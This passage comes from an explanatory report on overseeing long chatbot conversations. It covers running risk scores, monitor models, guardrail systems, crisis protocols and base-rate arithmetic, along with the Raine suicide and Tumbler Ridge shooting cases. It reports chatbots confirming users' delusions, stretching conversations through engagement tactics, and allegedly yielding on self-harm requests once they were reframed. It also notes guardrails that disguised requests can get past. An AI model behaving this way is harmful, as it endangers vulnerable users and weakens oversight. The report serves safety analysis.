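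These effects are modest and come from a small group of people, and the scoring model agreed with human judgements only about 78% of the time. Most of the histories also came from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, so a newer model had to continue conversations that it might never have got into. But the test may also understate the problem. When the team replayed the conversations with GPT-4o, 50.3% of its replies showed delusion-related behaviour, compared with 86.2% of the original replies. Some drop was expected because the team had picked harmful conversations, but the original chatbots may also have had memory or instructions that the replay lacked.

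A replay can't show how a model's replies change what the user says next. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated both sides. They based 30 invented users on 40 reported cases and ran 4,200 16-turn conversations with six models. In each conversation, the user's distress grew until they spoke of harming themselves or others. Each user had two versions, one who was only distressed and one who also held a delusion, such as believing the chatbot was sentient.

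In the last phase, a small open model called OLMo-3-7B directed users to outside help in 37.2% of turns when they were distressed but not deluded, and in 8.3% when they were both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened more often when there was a delusion. Some models therefore keep intervening in long conversations with deluded users, but an operator can't assume that its own model will.

The weaker models did recognise the distress. When asked to assess it, they rated it as moderate in nearly all the late turns of both delusional and non-delusional conversations. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer interventions (a correlation of −0.44), whereas in the others they were associated with slightly more (+0.26). Aquilina and colleagues hypothesise that each unchallenged premise makes it harder for the chatbot to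 step in later. This possibility gives designers a reason to count accepted premises as well as alarming words.

Chatbots may also lengthen the conversations in which this happens. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), an earlier study led by Moore, found that conversations containing certain chatbot tactics were twice as long as those without them. This is only a correlation, and a longer conversation gives any tactic more chances to appear.

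### Running risk scores

The simplest way to take history into account is to add up the scores. The smoothing that developers use for probes doesn't do this, because it produces an average, and the average of a hundred scores of 0.2 is still 0.2. A running score keeps most of its old value and adds the new one:

*R*ₜ = 0.9 *R*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ,

where *s*ₜ is the score of turn *t* and *R*ₜ the running score after it. The factor 0.9 makes old turns fade, so that one bad evening doesn't count against a user for ever.

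Suppose the lonely user's chatbot scores 0.2 on every turn, and the system flags the conversation when the running score passes 1.0. The running score is 0.2 after the first turn and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.38 after the second. It passes 1.0 at turn 7, although every turn scored far below the single-message threshold of 0.8.

Suppose a novelist is working on a murder scene with a chatbot. The conversation is harmless, but the classifier scores each turn 0.12 because of the subject.

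| Turn | Running score, lonely user (0.2 per turn) | Running score, novelist (0.12 per turn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 1.44 | 0.86 |
| 18 | 1.70 | 1.02 |

The system flags the novelist at turn 18. If every turn has the same score *s*, the running score climbs towards 10*s*, so the rule eventually flags any conversation that stays above 0.1 per turn. Whether it flags such a conversation therefore depends partly on how long the person talks. The rule also misses harm that builds very slowly. If "I'm always here for you" scores 0.05, repeating it two hundred times never brings the running score above 0.5.

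One fix is to subtract an allowance from each score before adding it, and never let the total fall below zero. With an allowance of 0.15 and no fading, the novelist's total stays at zero. The lonely user's total grows by only 0.05 per turn, so the system flags her conversation at turn 21 instead of turn 7. This reduces false positives but delays the warning, and it doesn't help with the slowest harm. No formula can distinguish a harmful conversation from a harmless one if both have the same scores. Distinguishing them requires better evidence, such as a classifier that responds to attempts to isolate the user but not to fictional murders.

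The operator also has to decide when to reset the total to zero. If the lonely user exchanges five messages an evening and the total resets overnight, it never gets past 0.82.

A system that keeps a running score of harm could correct the chatbot gradually instead of raising an alarm. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a tutoring chatbot that would keep a running score of its own negativity. As the score neared a limit, the system would first steer the chatbot towards gentler corrections, then require it to encourage the student. A false positive would do little harm, since the student would only get a kinder answer. The researchers offer this as a possible extension and have not tested it.

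### A second model that reads the whole conversation

A running score reduces each turn to a number and loses the connections between turns. A second model can read the text and detect, for example, that the user has stopped mentioning her sister.

Rereading a conversation after every exchange is as wasteful as rereading a reply every few tokens. With 200 exchanges of 300 tokens, the monitor processes about 6 million tokens instead of the 60,000 in a single reading. Reading after every tenth exchange reduces this to 630,000, but up to nine more exchanges can pass before the monitor detects a problem. The operator can also build a cascade, using a running score to select which conversations the second model reads.

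What the operator asks the second model to look for also matters. Aquilina and colleagues tested this on the four open models in their study. Before each reply, the chatbot's own model made a separate assessment, and the system added the result to the chatbot's instructions. Assessing distress made interventions more likely overall. It also reduced replies that enabled harm, but not when the user was deluded. Confirmation of delusions clearly fell only when the model first assessed whether the user held delusional beliefs and then wrote a recommendation for the reply. Even then, interventions remained rarer than in conversations without a delusion.

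Having the model summarise the conversation before replying made interventions less likely. The researchers suspect this is because the summary repeated the delusion. Operators that give their monitor a summary instead of the full text to save computing may run into the same problem.

The assessments were often wrong. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the turns in which the user expressed a delusion, while another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrongly detected delusions in 62% of the turns that contained only distress. A model that is easily drawn into a delusion may also be bad at detecting one, which is a reason to use a different and stronger model as the monitor. But even the best classifier of the four, Qwen3-30B, which had an F1 of 0.87, intervened at least once in only 11% of delusional conversations during the most dangerous phase when it had no extra instructions. Good detection is therefore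 not enough, and the monitor's finding has to trigger a definite instruction to the chatbot.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) also tested interventions during conversations. It found that delusion-related language grew over repeated exchanges and that adjusting the chatbot's replies to the current state of the conversation reduced this growth.

### Building guardrails from conversations

People may not foresee every pattern that a monitor's rules should cover, so *Lattice* has a language model write and revise the rules. Each rule, called a guardrail, is a written instruction that lists warning signs and exceptions, and the model applies it to a conversation in a separate call. Some warning signs appear only over several turns, such as repeated requests for increasingly offensive jokes.

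The first stage starts from 100 conversations that people have labelled harmful or harmless:

1. The system invents a user for each conversation and simulates a three-turn exchange.
2. It checks whether any guardrail triggers, and compares the result with the label.
3. If the guardrails missed a harmful case, it broadens a related guardrail or writes a new one. If they flagged a harmless case, it narrows the guardrail responsible.
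4. It deletes guardrails that never trigger and merges similar ones.
5. It goes back to the best earlier set if the F1 score has fallen.

Over several rounds, the number of guardrails fell from 23 to 6, while F1 on the labelled examples rose from 82% to 93%. The whole process took 46 minutes and cost about $20.

On 652 new conversations, the finished set scored an F1 of 91%, against 87% for NeMo Guardrails, 66% for Llama Guard 3 and 48% for the keyword list. NeMo ran on the same language model as *Lattice*, so the four-point lead over it is the most informative comparison. Llama Guard caught only half of the harmful conversations, but it applied Meta's definitions of harm, while *Lattice* had learned the dataset's definitions from examples.

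The second stage revises the guardrails after release. Each new conversation goes through the specialised guardrails and one general safety check. If only the general check triggers, the system treats the conversation as a possible gap, generates variations in which a simulated user tries to get past the guardrails, and rewrites any guardrails that fail. In a test on 100 conversations about ethics, the system found 8 gaps, generated 24 variations and made 5 changes. F1 rose from 86% to 93%. According to the paper's pseudocode, the system calculates both figures on the same conversations it searched for gaps, so the gain on unfamiliar conversations could be smaller.

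None of this took place in a live product, and three simulated turns are far too few for dependence to develop. The revision stage also relies on the general check to catch what the other guardrails miss. If neither the general check nor the other guardrails flag a chatbot that slowly isolates its user, the system does not detect the gap.

### Controlling the course of a conversation

In Ramnauth and colleagues' Grounded Observer design, an observer model checks another model's proposed replies against explicit rules. The observer first measures features of the reply and of the conversation so far. Each rule, called an overlay, sets a requirement for those features, and a setting called rigidity determines how far a reply may fall short of it.

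In one of their examples, a reply must score at least 0.50 for empathy whenever the user is clearly frustrated. The user's frustration is estimated at 0.82, and the chatbot proposes a reply that scores 0.21 for empathy, 0.29 below the minimum. With a tolerance of 0.05, the observer rejects the reply and sends the chatbot the reason. A second attempt that scores 0.47 is only 0.03 short, so the observer accepts it, perhaps with a note to be warmer next time. With a tolerance of 0.01, the observer would reject that reply too. If the chatbot keeps failing, the system can use a prepared reply. Because the frustration estimate draws on earlier turns, the same reply may pass early in a conversation and fail later.

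The team built three systems on this design, all of them involving robots.

In a comparison, language models that were only instructed to make small talk still drifted towards giving information and advice. The observer checked each reply for properties such as brevity, tone and specificity. Each rule tolerated small lapses, but together the rules kept the conversation casual.

**Autism therapy at home.** A robot spent weeks in the homes of autistic adults, practising small talk with them and giving feedback. The observer had stricter rules here, for instance against abrupt changes of subject, and checked for patterns such as repeated failures to respond. Other classifiers determined whether a session should start. If several people were present and seemed to be talking, the robot stayed silent. Ramnauth and colleagues report that doing nothing was often the most important safety behaviour.

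For a month, a robot worked in a school room where pupils from kindergarten to fifth grade went to calm down. Each activity, such as breathing exercises or drawing, had its own observer. A higher-level observer decided when to start, stop or switch activities, based on signals such as long silences, repeated refusals and fixation on one topic. An open question might help a calm child but overwhelm an upset one, so the rules had to change with the child's state.

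These deployments used the design with real people for long periods, which *Lattice* did not do. But Ramnauth and colleagues call them "existence proofs" and concede that they don't show the observer to be better than other methods. The systems also used language models older than GPT-4o, and the school robot worked largely from templates. How well the design would work for a general chatbot with millions of users is not yet known.

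In another of their ideas, not yet implemented, the observer would simulate the next few turns before the chatbot sends a reply. Suppose a user writes that nobody would care if they disappeared, and the chatbot proposes some kind words and a good night's sleep. The reply contains nothing objectionable, but if the simulated user often answers that they have already made up their mind, the system would reject the reply and start the crisis protocol. The simulation would add delay, and its value would depend on how realistically a model can play a person in despair.

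### Limits on session length and memory

An operator can also shorten conversations, and some laws already require break reminders. Moore and colleagues' findings give a technical reason to do so, because hundreds of earlier messages no longer influence a chatbot's replies when it starts afresh. But the failure rate for discouraging self-harm was 30% even without the extra messages, so a fresh start would not make such a chatbot safe. The user also keeps her beliefs and her attachment to the chatbot. Closing a session may change little if the product carries memories into the next one, though Moore and colleagues did not test memory systems.

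Erasing a chatbot's memory could itself cause distress. Participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* often worried that someone would erase their "conscious" chatbot. A user with that fear might see a sudden reset as the erasure happening.

The monitor, by contrast, needs a long record to recognise a pattern that develops slowly. An operator could therefore give the chatbot a short memory and the monitor a longer one, but storing intimate conversations creates privacy risks. None of these studies compared users with and without a session limit, so the right session length is unknown.

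### Adjusting oversight to the user's situation

Xu and colleagues object to applying one strict rule to everybody, because people who lose a chatbot's support don't automatically gain human support and may move to a product with fewer safeguards. Rules for listed groups, such as older adults, miss a user outside those groups whose crisis began last month, and restrict group members who are doing fine. Xu and colleagues propose that the system respond to the user's situation, and they distinguish five kinds of situation: physical, emotional, cognitive, autonomy (the user's decisions may no longer be her own) and relational.

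Their procedure is a loop in which the system looks for cues in the conversation, identifies one or more situations and decides which ethical principles matter most. It then adapts the reply, escalates if the danger is severe and present, and reassesses as the conversation changes. A user's membership of a group can raise the level of protection when the system weighs the principles, but it doesn't decide the outcome. This matters most for children, who may be learning what a relationship is from thousands of ordinary chats, none of which contains a warning sign.

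Suppose the lonely user writes that she would rather talk to the chatbot than to her friends, and that she felt awful when the service was down. These cues point to a relational situation, and perhaps an emotional one. The chatbot would stay calm and friendly, avoid endearments and any claim to understand her better than others do, and ask about a friend she once mentioned. It would not call anyone, because nothing suggests immediate danger. If she later describes a pleasant dinner with that friend, the system would loosen these limits.

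Four restrictions apply throughout. The system should infer only what it needs for the reply, so it doesn't have to decide whether the user is depressed. Its assessment should stop applying when the situation ends. The user should be able to dispute the assessment and see the conversation change as a result. Any intervention should be proportionate to the danger and, where possible, reversible.

Xu and colleagues have not built or tested the loop. They describe what systems should do, and acknowledge that this is more than current systems reliably deliver. The loop may also be hard to put into practice, because they say a relational pattern is visible only across many conversations, yet they want no lasting classification of the user. A running score that fades might satisfy both demands if the operator carried it from one session to the next. If the score is multiplied by 0.9 each turn,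 about a tenth of it remains after 22 turns without new signs, and about a hundredth after 44. But the faster the score fades, the more easily the system misses a pattern that takes months to form.

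## What happens after a warning sign is detected?

When a monitor flags a conversation, the operator has to decide how to respond. Responses range from rewording the chatbot's reply to asking the police to visit the user. Even when the alarm is accurate, the wrong response, or none, leaves the user no safer. Operators can make these decisions in advance in a crisis protocol, a written procedure for users who show signs of suicide, self-harm or another emergency. Some laws now require operators to have such a protocol.

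### Responses from mildest to strongest

The triggers and timings below are typical, but products differ.

| Response | Usual trigger | How soon it takes effect | Harm if the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer | The draft reply breaks a rule, or the user seems upset | Before the reply appears | A vague or patronising answer |
| Refusal | A request for dangerous instructions | Before the reply appears | The user loses useful information and may feel rejected |
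| More careful model | A high or rising risk score | Within seconds | A slower reply and a sudden change of tone |
| Crisis-line notice | Signs of suicidal thinking | With the next reply | Slight, unless it appears so often that users ignore it |
| Pause or end | A very long session, or repeated harmful requests | At once | A person in distress loses someone to talk to |
| Notice to a parent or trusted contact | Signs of acute distress | Minutes to hours | Someone learns a secret, possibly the person the user fears |
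| Human review | A serious or unclear flag | Minutes to days | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Emergency services or police | Imminent danger to life | After any review, plus travel time | A frightening or even dangerous visit |

The strongest responses are the slowest. Software can reword a reply in a second or two, but a response that needs another person takes minutes at best. In an emergency, the user therefore gets the milder responses first, and the operator has to plan what the chatbot does until help arrives.

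Changing an answer is often better than refusing, because many questions about dangerous subjects have a harmless purpose. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) says the company allows discussion of violence for historical or educational reasons but aims to leave out detailed instructions.

OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests about methods of suicide or self-harm and to show local crisis resources. The Associated Press (2025) reported on a RAND Corporation study in which ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude generally avoided giving specific how-to guidance in response to the most dangerous questions, but were inconsistent on less extreme questions whose answers could still hurt someone. All three companies have since released new models, so the study is weak evidence of how their chatbots respond today.

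Moving the user to a more careful model changes which model writes the reply, whereas a cascade only changes which model checks it. The move could help a lot, given how widely models differed in Aquilina and colleagues' simulations. But the new model inherits the old model's replies as part of the conversation and may imitate them. A user who has talked to the same companion for months may also find the sudden change of voice upsetting.

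A crisis-line notice still depends on the user to make the call, which someone who has decided to hide their distress may never do.

Pausing the conversation is a mild response if the user can decline it. OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use. Ending the conversation is much harsher. It makes sense when somebody keeps trying to get instructions for an attack, but a user in despair may have nobody else to talk to at the time. An operator should at least offer that user a way to reach a person before ending the conversation.

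Contacting other people can do the most good and the most damage, and an apology can't undo a mistake. If a teenager tells a chatbot that violence at home has led to suicidal thoughts, alerting the violent parent could make things worse. If police visit a novelist because of a fictional murder scene, the novelist may stop using the chatbot for anything personal.

### What OpenAI says it does

OpenAI has described separate procedures for users who may harm themselves and users who may harm others. The details below come from the company's own account from February to May 2026, and other operators may do things differently.

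For teenagers, the self-harm procedure relies on parental controls, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025 (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). A parent links their account to the teenager's but can't read the conversations. If the software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message and push notification. OpenAI says it shares only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe.

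Adults can choose somebody themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published on May 7, describes an optional feature that works as follows:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the role.
2. Monitoring software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
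4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app. It mentions that self-harm came up and links to advice, but includes no details of the chat.

The third step gives the user some help before any human has read the conversation. It also gives them a chance to reach out to a friend first, which is probably better than the friend learning of the problem from a company. A user who doesn't want the friend to know may stop talking or claim it was a joke.

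Leaving the details out of the notification protects the user's privacy, but the contact then has to guess how urgent the situation is. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect exactly what someone is going through. Some of the users who most need a contact may also never sign up. A lonely user whose chatbot keeps criticizing her friends, for example, may have nobody she wants to name.

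Parent alerts have a similar gap, because they only cover linked accounts. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody alerted them. If that is true, either the system failed to act on a linked account, or the accounts weren't linked and the safeguard failed because it depends on parents setting it up in advance.

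OpenAI's position on calling the police about self-harm has been more restrictive. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) reported in August that the company was not referring such conversations to law enforcement. OpenAI's April and May 2026 statements mention notifying police only about danger to others. When users are a danger to themselves, ChatGPT encourages them to contact emergency services. Under the procedure in those statements, a user with no linked parent or trusted contact has to make that call themselves.

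OpenAI's procedure for detecting signs of violence starts with software that scans content and behaviour, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools. OpenAI says that trained staff then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Users can appeal against bans. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. The company gives no target time for the staff reviews, although a threat against a school could be as urgent as a suicidal message.

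### When people read the conversation

People almost never approve a consumer chatbot's reply before it is sent, because replies appear within seconds and a person would need longer than that just to read the conversation. People make their judgements earlier, when they write the policy or approve prepared answers for the system to use.

A human reviewer can join a conversation if it lasts long enough. When a user and a chatbot complete an exchange every two minutes and the reviewer takes an hour to decide, the chatbot has to handle 30 more exchanges in the meantime. The user may also have closed the app by then. An alert can still help, because the danger often outlasts the chat, but the operator needs a way to reach the user or someone close to them.

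Other reviews happen only after the conversation is over. These include appeals against bans and, in practice, any investigation that takes days. They can protect people from a user's later actions, but they can't improve the chatbot's replies in that conversation.

Human review is only useful if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the software. People who check a machine's verdicts may come to trust them too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Fatigue can cause the opposite mistake, since a reviewer who has dismissed a long run of false alarms may skim the next real one. Take the earlier example in which one alarm in twelve is real, and suppose that a reviewer handles twelve of them:

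| Reviewer (invented figures) | Real alarm confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Share of notices that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 of 1 | 1 of 11 | 50% |
| Trusts the software too much | 1 of 1 | 5 of 11 | 83% |
| Tired of false alarms | 0 of 1 | 0 of 11 | No notices sent |

Even the careful reviewer sends as many wrong notices as right ones. The tired reviewer looks excellent if the operator counts only complaints about wrongful alerts, because users whom the reviewer missed don't complain. An operator could detect both problems by occasionally giving reviewers conversations where it already knows the right decision. In its 2026 statements, OpenAI describes its reviewers' training and restricted access to user data, but gives no figures on how often they overrule the software or are right.

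Reviewers also have less information than a friend or a doctor would. They can't hear the user's voice, and they may not know whether a description of violence is a plan, a fantasy or a short story. They work under the operator's rules, so a reviewer may worry about a user but lack the authority to call anyone.

### The Raine family's complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their original complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that the company's software detected the crisis in real time but that no effective response followed. OpenAI disputes their account, and the figures below are the family's allegations unless another source is named.

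OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory also stored Adam's age, which was 16.

If those figures are right, a weekly count of flags would have been enough to detect the pattern, without the elaborate monitors that researchers have proposed for long conversations. Even a strict threshold of 0.9 would have produced 23 alarms, so the threshold wasn't the main obstacle either.

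The last photograph Adam uploaded, a few hours before his death, is the exception. It showed his preparations, yet the software gave it a self-harm score of 0%. A check that considered the previous months as well as the image should have treated almost anything he sent that night as urgent.

The parents allege that ChatGPT answered explicit statements of suicidal intent with gentle suggestions to seek help, then carried on talking. They say it sometimes resisted a dangerous request but gave way when Adam offered a different reason for asking. They also cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a document about the model's safety tests, which may help explain this behavior. According to the card, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly in 100% of single-message tests but only 73.5% of tests with several turns.

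According to the complaint, no safety mechanism ended a conversation, alerted his parents or insisted on human help. The parents argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations because ChatGPT already blocked requests for copyrighted text. However, the examples they quote are refusals of single requests, and in one ChatGPT goes on to offer help with something else. They show that OpenAI could enforce a firm refusal, which would have mattered here, but not that it had a working system for ending conversations with people in crisis.

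In November 2025, OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also cited his statements that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, adds that the company accused the family of quoting the chats selectively and argued that Adam had broken its terms of service, which forbid asking for advice about suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT exactly as it was programmed to act.

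The terms-of-service argument does little to help design oversight, though it may matter for liability. A crisis protocol has to deal with users like a suicidal teenager who asks a question the terms forbid.

OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals is consistent with the 377 flags. If both numbers are right, the system repeatedly detected the danger and kept giving the same mild response. The first referral was reasonable, but by the twentieth there was strong evidence that referrals weren't working. A protocol therefore needs a rule for what to do when referrals fail. For instance, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts again after three helpline notices, the system could move them to a more careful model and call in a reviewer.

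It is less clear whom that reviewer could have contacted. Parental controls didn't exist until five months after Adam's death, so OpenAI had no established way to alert a parent. The allegations also don't establish that an alert would have saved him. OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people he trusted for help and that they had ignored him. The chat logs in OpenAI's filing are sealed, so outsiders can't compare the two accounts with the full conversations.

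The parents have since filed a *First Amended Complaint*. Other families have also sued. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that California has combined many of the private suits into one proceeding. Families were still pursuing their claims in a San Francisco court at the start of December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

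### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. DW reports that she shot her mother and stepbrother at home before attacking a secondary school. OpenAI had known about one of her ChatGPT accounts for eight months.

OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 while searching for violence-related misuse. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* describes messages with troubling violent scenarios. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026) and other outlets, which cited The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police until after the attack. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that contact in *RCMP confirm police were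 contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

The detection worked and people reviewed the case, but OpenAI said the messages didn't meet its threshold for a referral. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes that threshold as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", whereas eWEEK has "credible and imminent". A believable plan for some unspecified day next year would be enough to call the police under the first wording, but under the second, reviewers would have to wait until the date was close, and a user may never mention a date to a chatbot.

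OpenAI's April 2026 statement applies the phrase "imminent and credible" to a risk rather than a plan. The company now describes its criteria as flexible, because a user may pose a real danger without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. This flexibility addresses the apparent weakness of the old rule, but it also gives reviewers more discretion, so two reviewers may treat similar users differently.

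Banning a user is a sensible penalty for misusing a product, since it stops the product from helping with an attack. But a ban doesn't warn anyone or get the user any help, and the operator can no longer see what the user does next. After her ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her as the suspect. OpenAI now says that a ban may include closing a user's other accounts and trying to detect new ones.

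The operator had options between banning the user and calling the police. It could have kept her account open with a more restricted chatbot and had a reviewer check it every few days, or had the chatbot press her to seek help. Keeping a potentially violent customer would have carried its own risks, and the decision would be hard to defend if she then attacked. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), a central question in the lawsuits over the shooting is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems. This suggests that the procedures for self-harm and violence shouldn't be too separate, because one user may need both.

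Altman apologised in April for the failure to alert the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". But the outcome alone can't show that the decision in June 2025 was unreasonable. Judging that would require knowing how many other accounts with similar messages OpenAI flagged that year, and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone. If there were thousands and almost all were harmless, a rule strict enough to catch this case would have sent the police to many innocent people. The case for calling the police would be strong if there were only twenty such accounts.

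The province, a school district and private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI and Altman. The province argues that the company was negligent in not warning the police. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that it shouldn't have the same duty as a psychotherapist to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. The argument has some merit, because a therapist knows her patients and can question them face to face, while OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. But it is weaker once the company's staff have picked out one account and debated whether to report it, because they then have a written record of what the user said, which many therapists don't have.

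The public may soon be able to judge how clear the warning was. On December 3, 2026, California federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed, Infobae reports. She ordered the parties to file largely unredacted versions of the lawsuits by December 8, leaving out one name and any practical instructions for making weapons. The parties still have to agree on what to redact from the complete chat logs.

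## How well does real-time oversight work?

Suppose a chatbot holds 1,000,000 conversations, and 1,000 of them involve a person at risk. The detector from the earlier customer-service example finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 10,890 alerts, of which 900 (8%) are correct. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert, reviewing them all takes about 908 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 113 people.

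Reducing false positives helps much more than catching the last few cases. If the detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations, it raises 1,899 alerts, 47% of them are right, and the reviews take 158 hours. If it instead finds every person at risk but still wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only 9% of the alerts are right. In general, the share of alerts that are right is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

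where *b* is the base rate, *r* is the share of real cases that the detector finds, and *f* is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. For half of the alerts to be right, *f* has to be about as small as *rb*, which is 0.09% here. A test with 1,000 harmless conversations can barely measure a rate that low, because it would produce about one false positive.

A detector's error rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. If its mistakes are independent, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages will flag about 2% of harmless conversations with 20 user messages. The mistakes probably aren't independent, since a novelist's messages about a murder all look suspicious for the same reason, but an operator still can't treat a rate per message as a rate per conversation.

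### How common the problems are

The base rate in a general chatbot may be well below one in a thousand. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates how often three kinds of problem appear in ChatGPT. The last column below, which is not from OpenAI, applies the detector from the first example to individual messages.

| Possible signs of | Users in a given week | Messages | Alerts that would be right |
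|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 4.3% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 2.6% |

In the first row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs. Some users and messages are counted in more than one row.

These small percentages still represent many people. Bentley, Belli and colleagues estimate in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* that roughly 1.2 million users a week show signs of a suicide plan or intent. Spending five minutes reviewing each user would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time reviewers, even if the detector raised no false alarms.

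OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when cases are this rare. If whatever detector it uses to count the messages wrongly flagged one harmless message in 4,000, those errors would account for half of the 0.05%. The announcement gives no error rate for the measurement, so the figures are useful mainly as orders of magnitude.

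### Comparisons of guardrail models

Most published comparisons of guardrails come from teams that built one of the systems being compared. They also tend to rank systems by F1, and the ranking can change completely when harm is rare.

*Lattice* reports each system's precision and recall on a test set in which half the conversations are harmful. Those figures are enough to calculate how often each system flagged a harmless conversation. The table applies those rates to the million conversations above.

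| System | F1 in the test | Harmless conversations flagged | Alerts per million conversations | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lattice* | 91% | 10% | 104,000 | 0.9% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 87% | 20% | 205,000 | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 1% | 10,700 | 4.7% |
| Keyword list | 48% | 2% | 17,100 | 1.9% |

The two systems with the best F1 now have the lowest share of correct alerts. Llama Guard looks much better than before, but it would miss 500 of the 1,000 people at risk, compared with 70 for *Lattice*. *Lattice* would be very hard to use alone if an operator sends every alert to a human reviewer, but it might work well as the first stage of a cascade.

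The calculation is rough. The harmless test conversations were probably harder to classify than a request for a recipe, so real traffic should produce fewer false alarms. Llama Guard's 1% is also based on only about three mistakes.

Other tests have also found high false-positive rates. *Exstill* (2026) compared six guardrail models on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. Its own larger model flagged 9.8% of harmless content, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The larger model's developers ran the comparison, and the benchmarks may contain many harmless items that look dangerous. But for half of the alerts in the example to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, roughly a hundredth of the lowest rate in this test.

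*TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, compared 18 guardrail models and reported missed cases and false positives separately, so an operator can combine the two rates with its own base rate. The balance between the two errors varied widely. Google's ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged harmless content much more often than they missed harmful content. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced models, missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.11% of harmless ones. The benchmark also confirmed that guardrails remain vulnerable, to varying degrees, to deliberately disguised requests.

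No guardrail is best at everything. In a multilingual comparison, *PGuard* (2026) found that the best model varied with the benchmark and the text being classified. On one set of conversations, one model was best at classifying users' messages and another at classifying replies. An operator that buys a guardrail because of its average score may therefore get one that is mediocre at the task it needs.

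Users who write in other languages often get weaker protection. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper from another guardrail developer, reports F1 scores by language for users' messages:

| Model | English | Arabic | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 75.8 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, strict mode | 90.2 | 75.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, strict mode | 92.1 | 88.4 | 75.3 |

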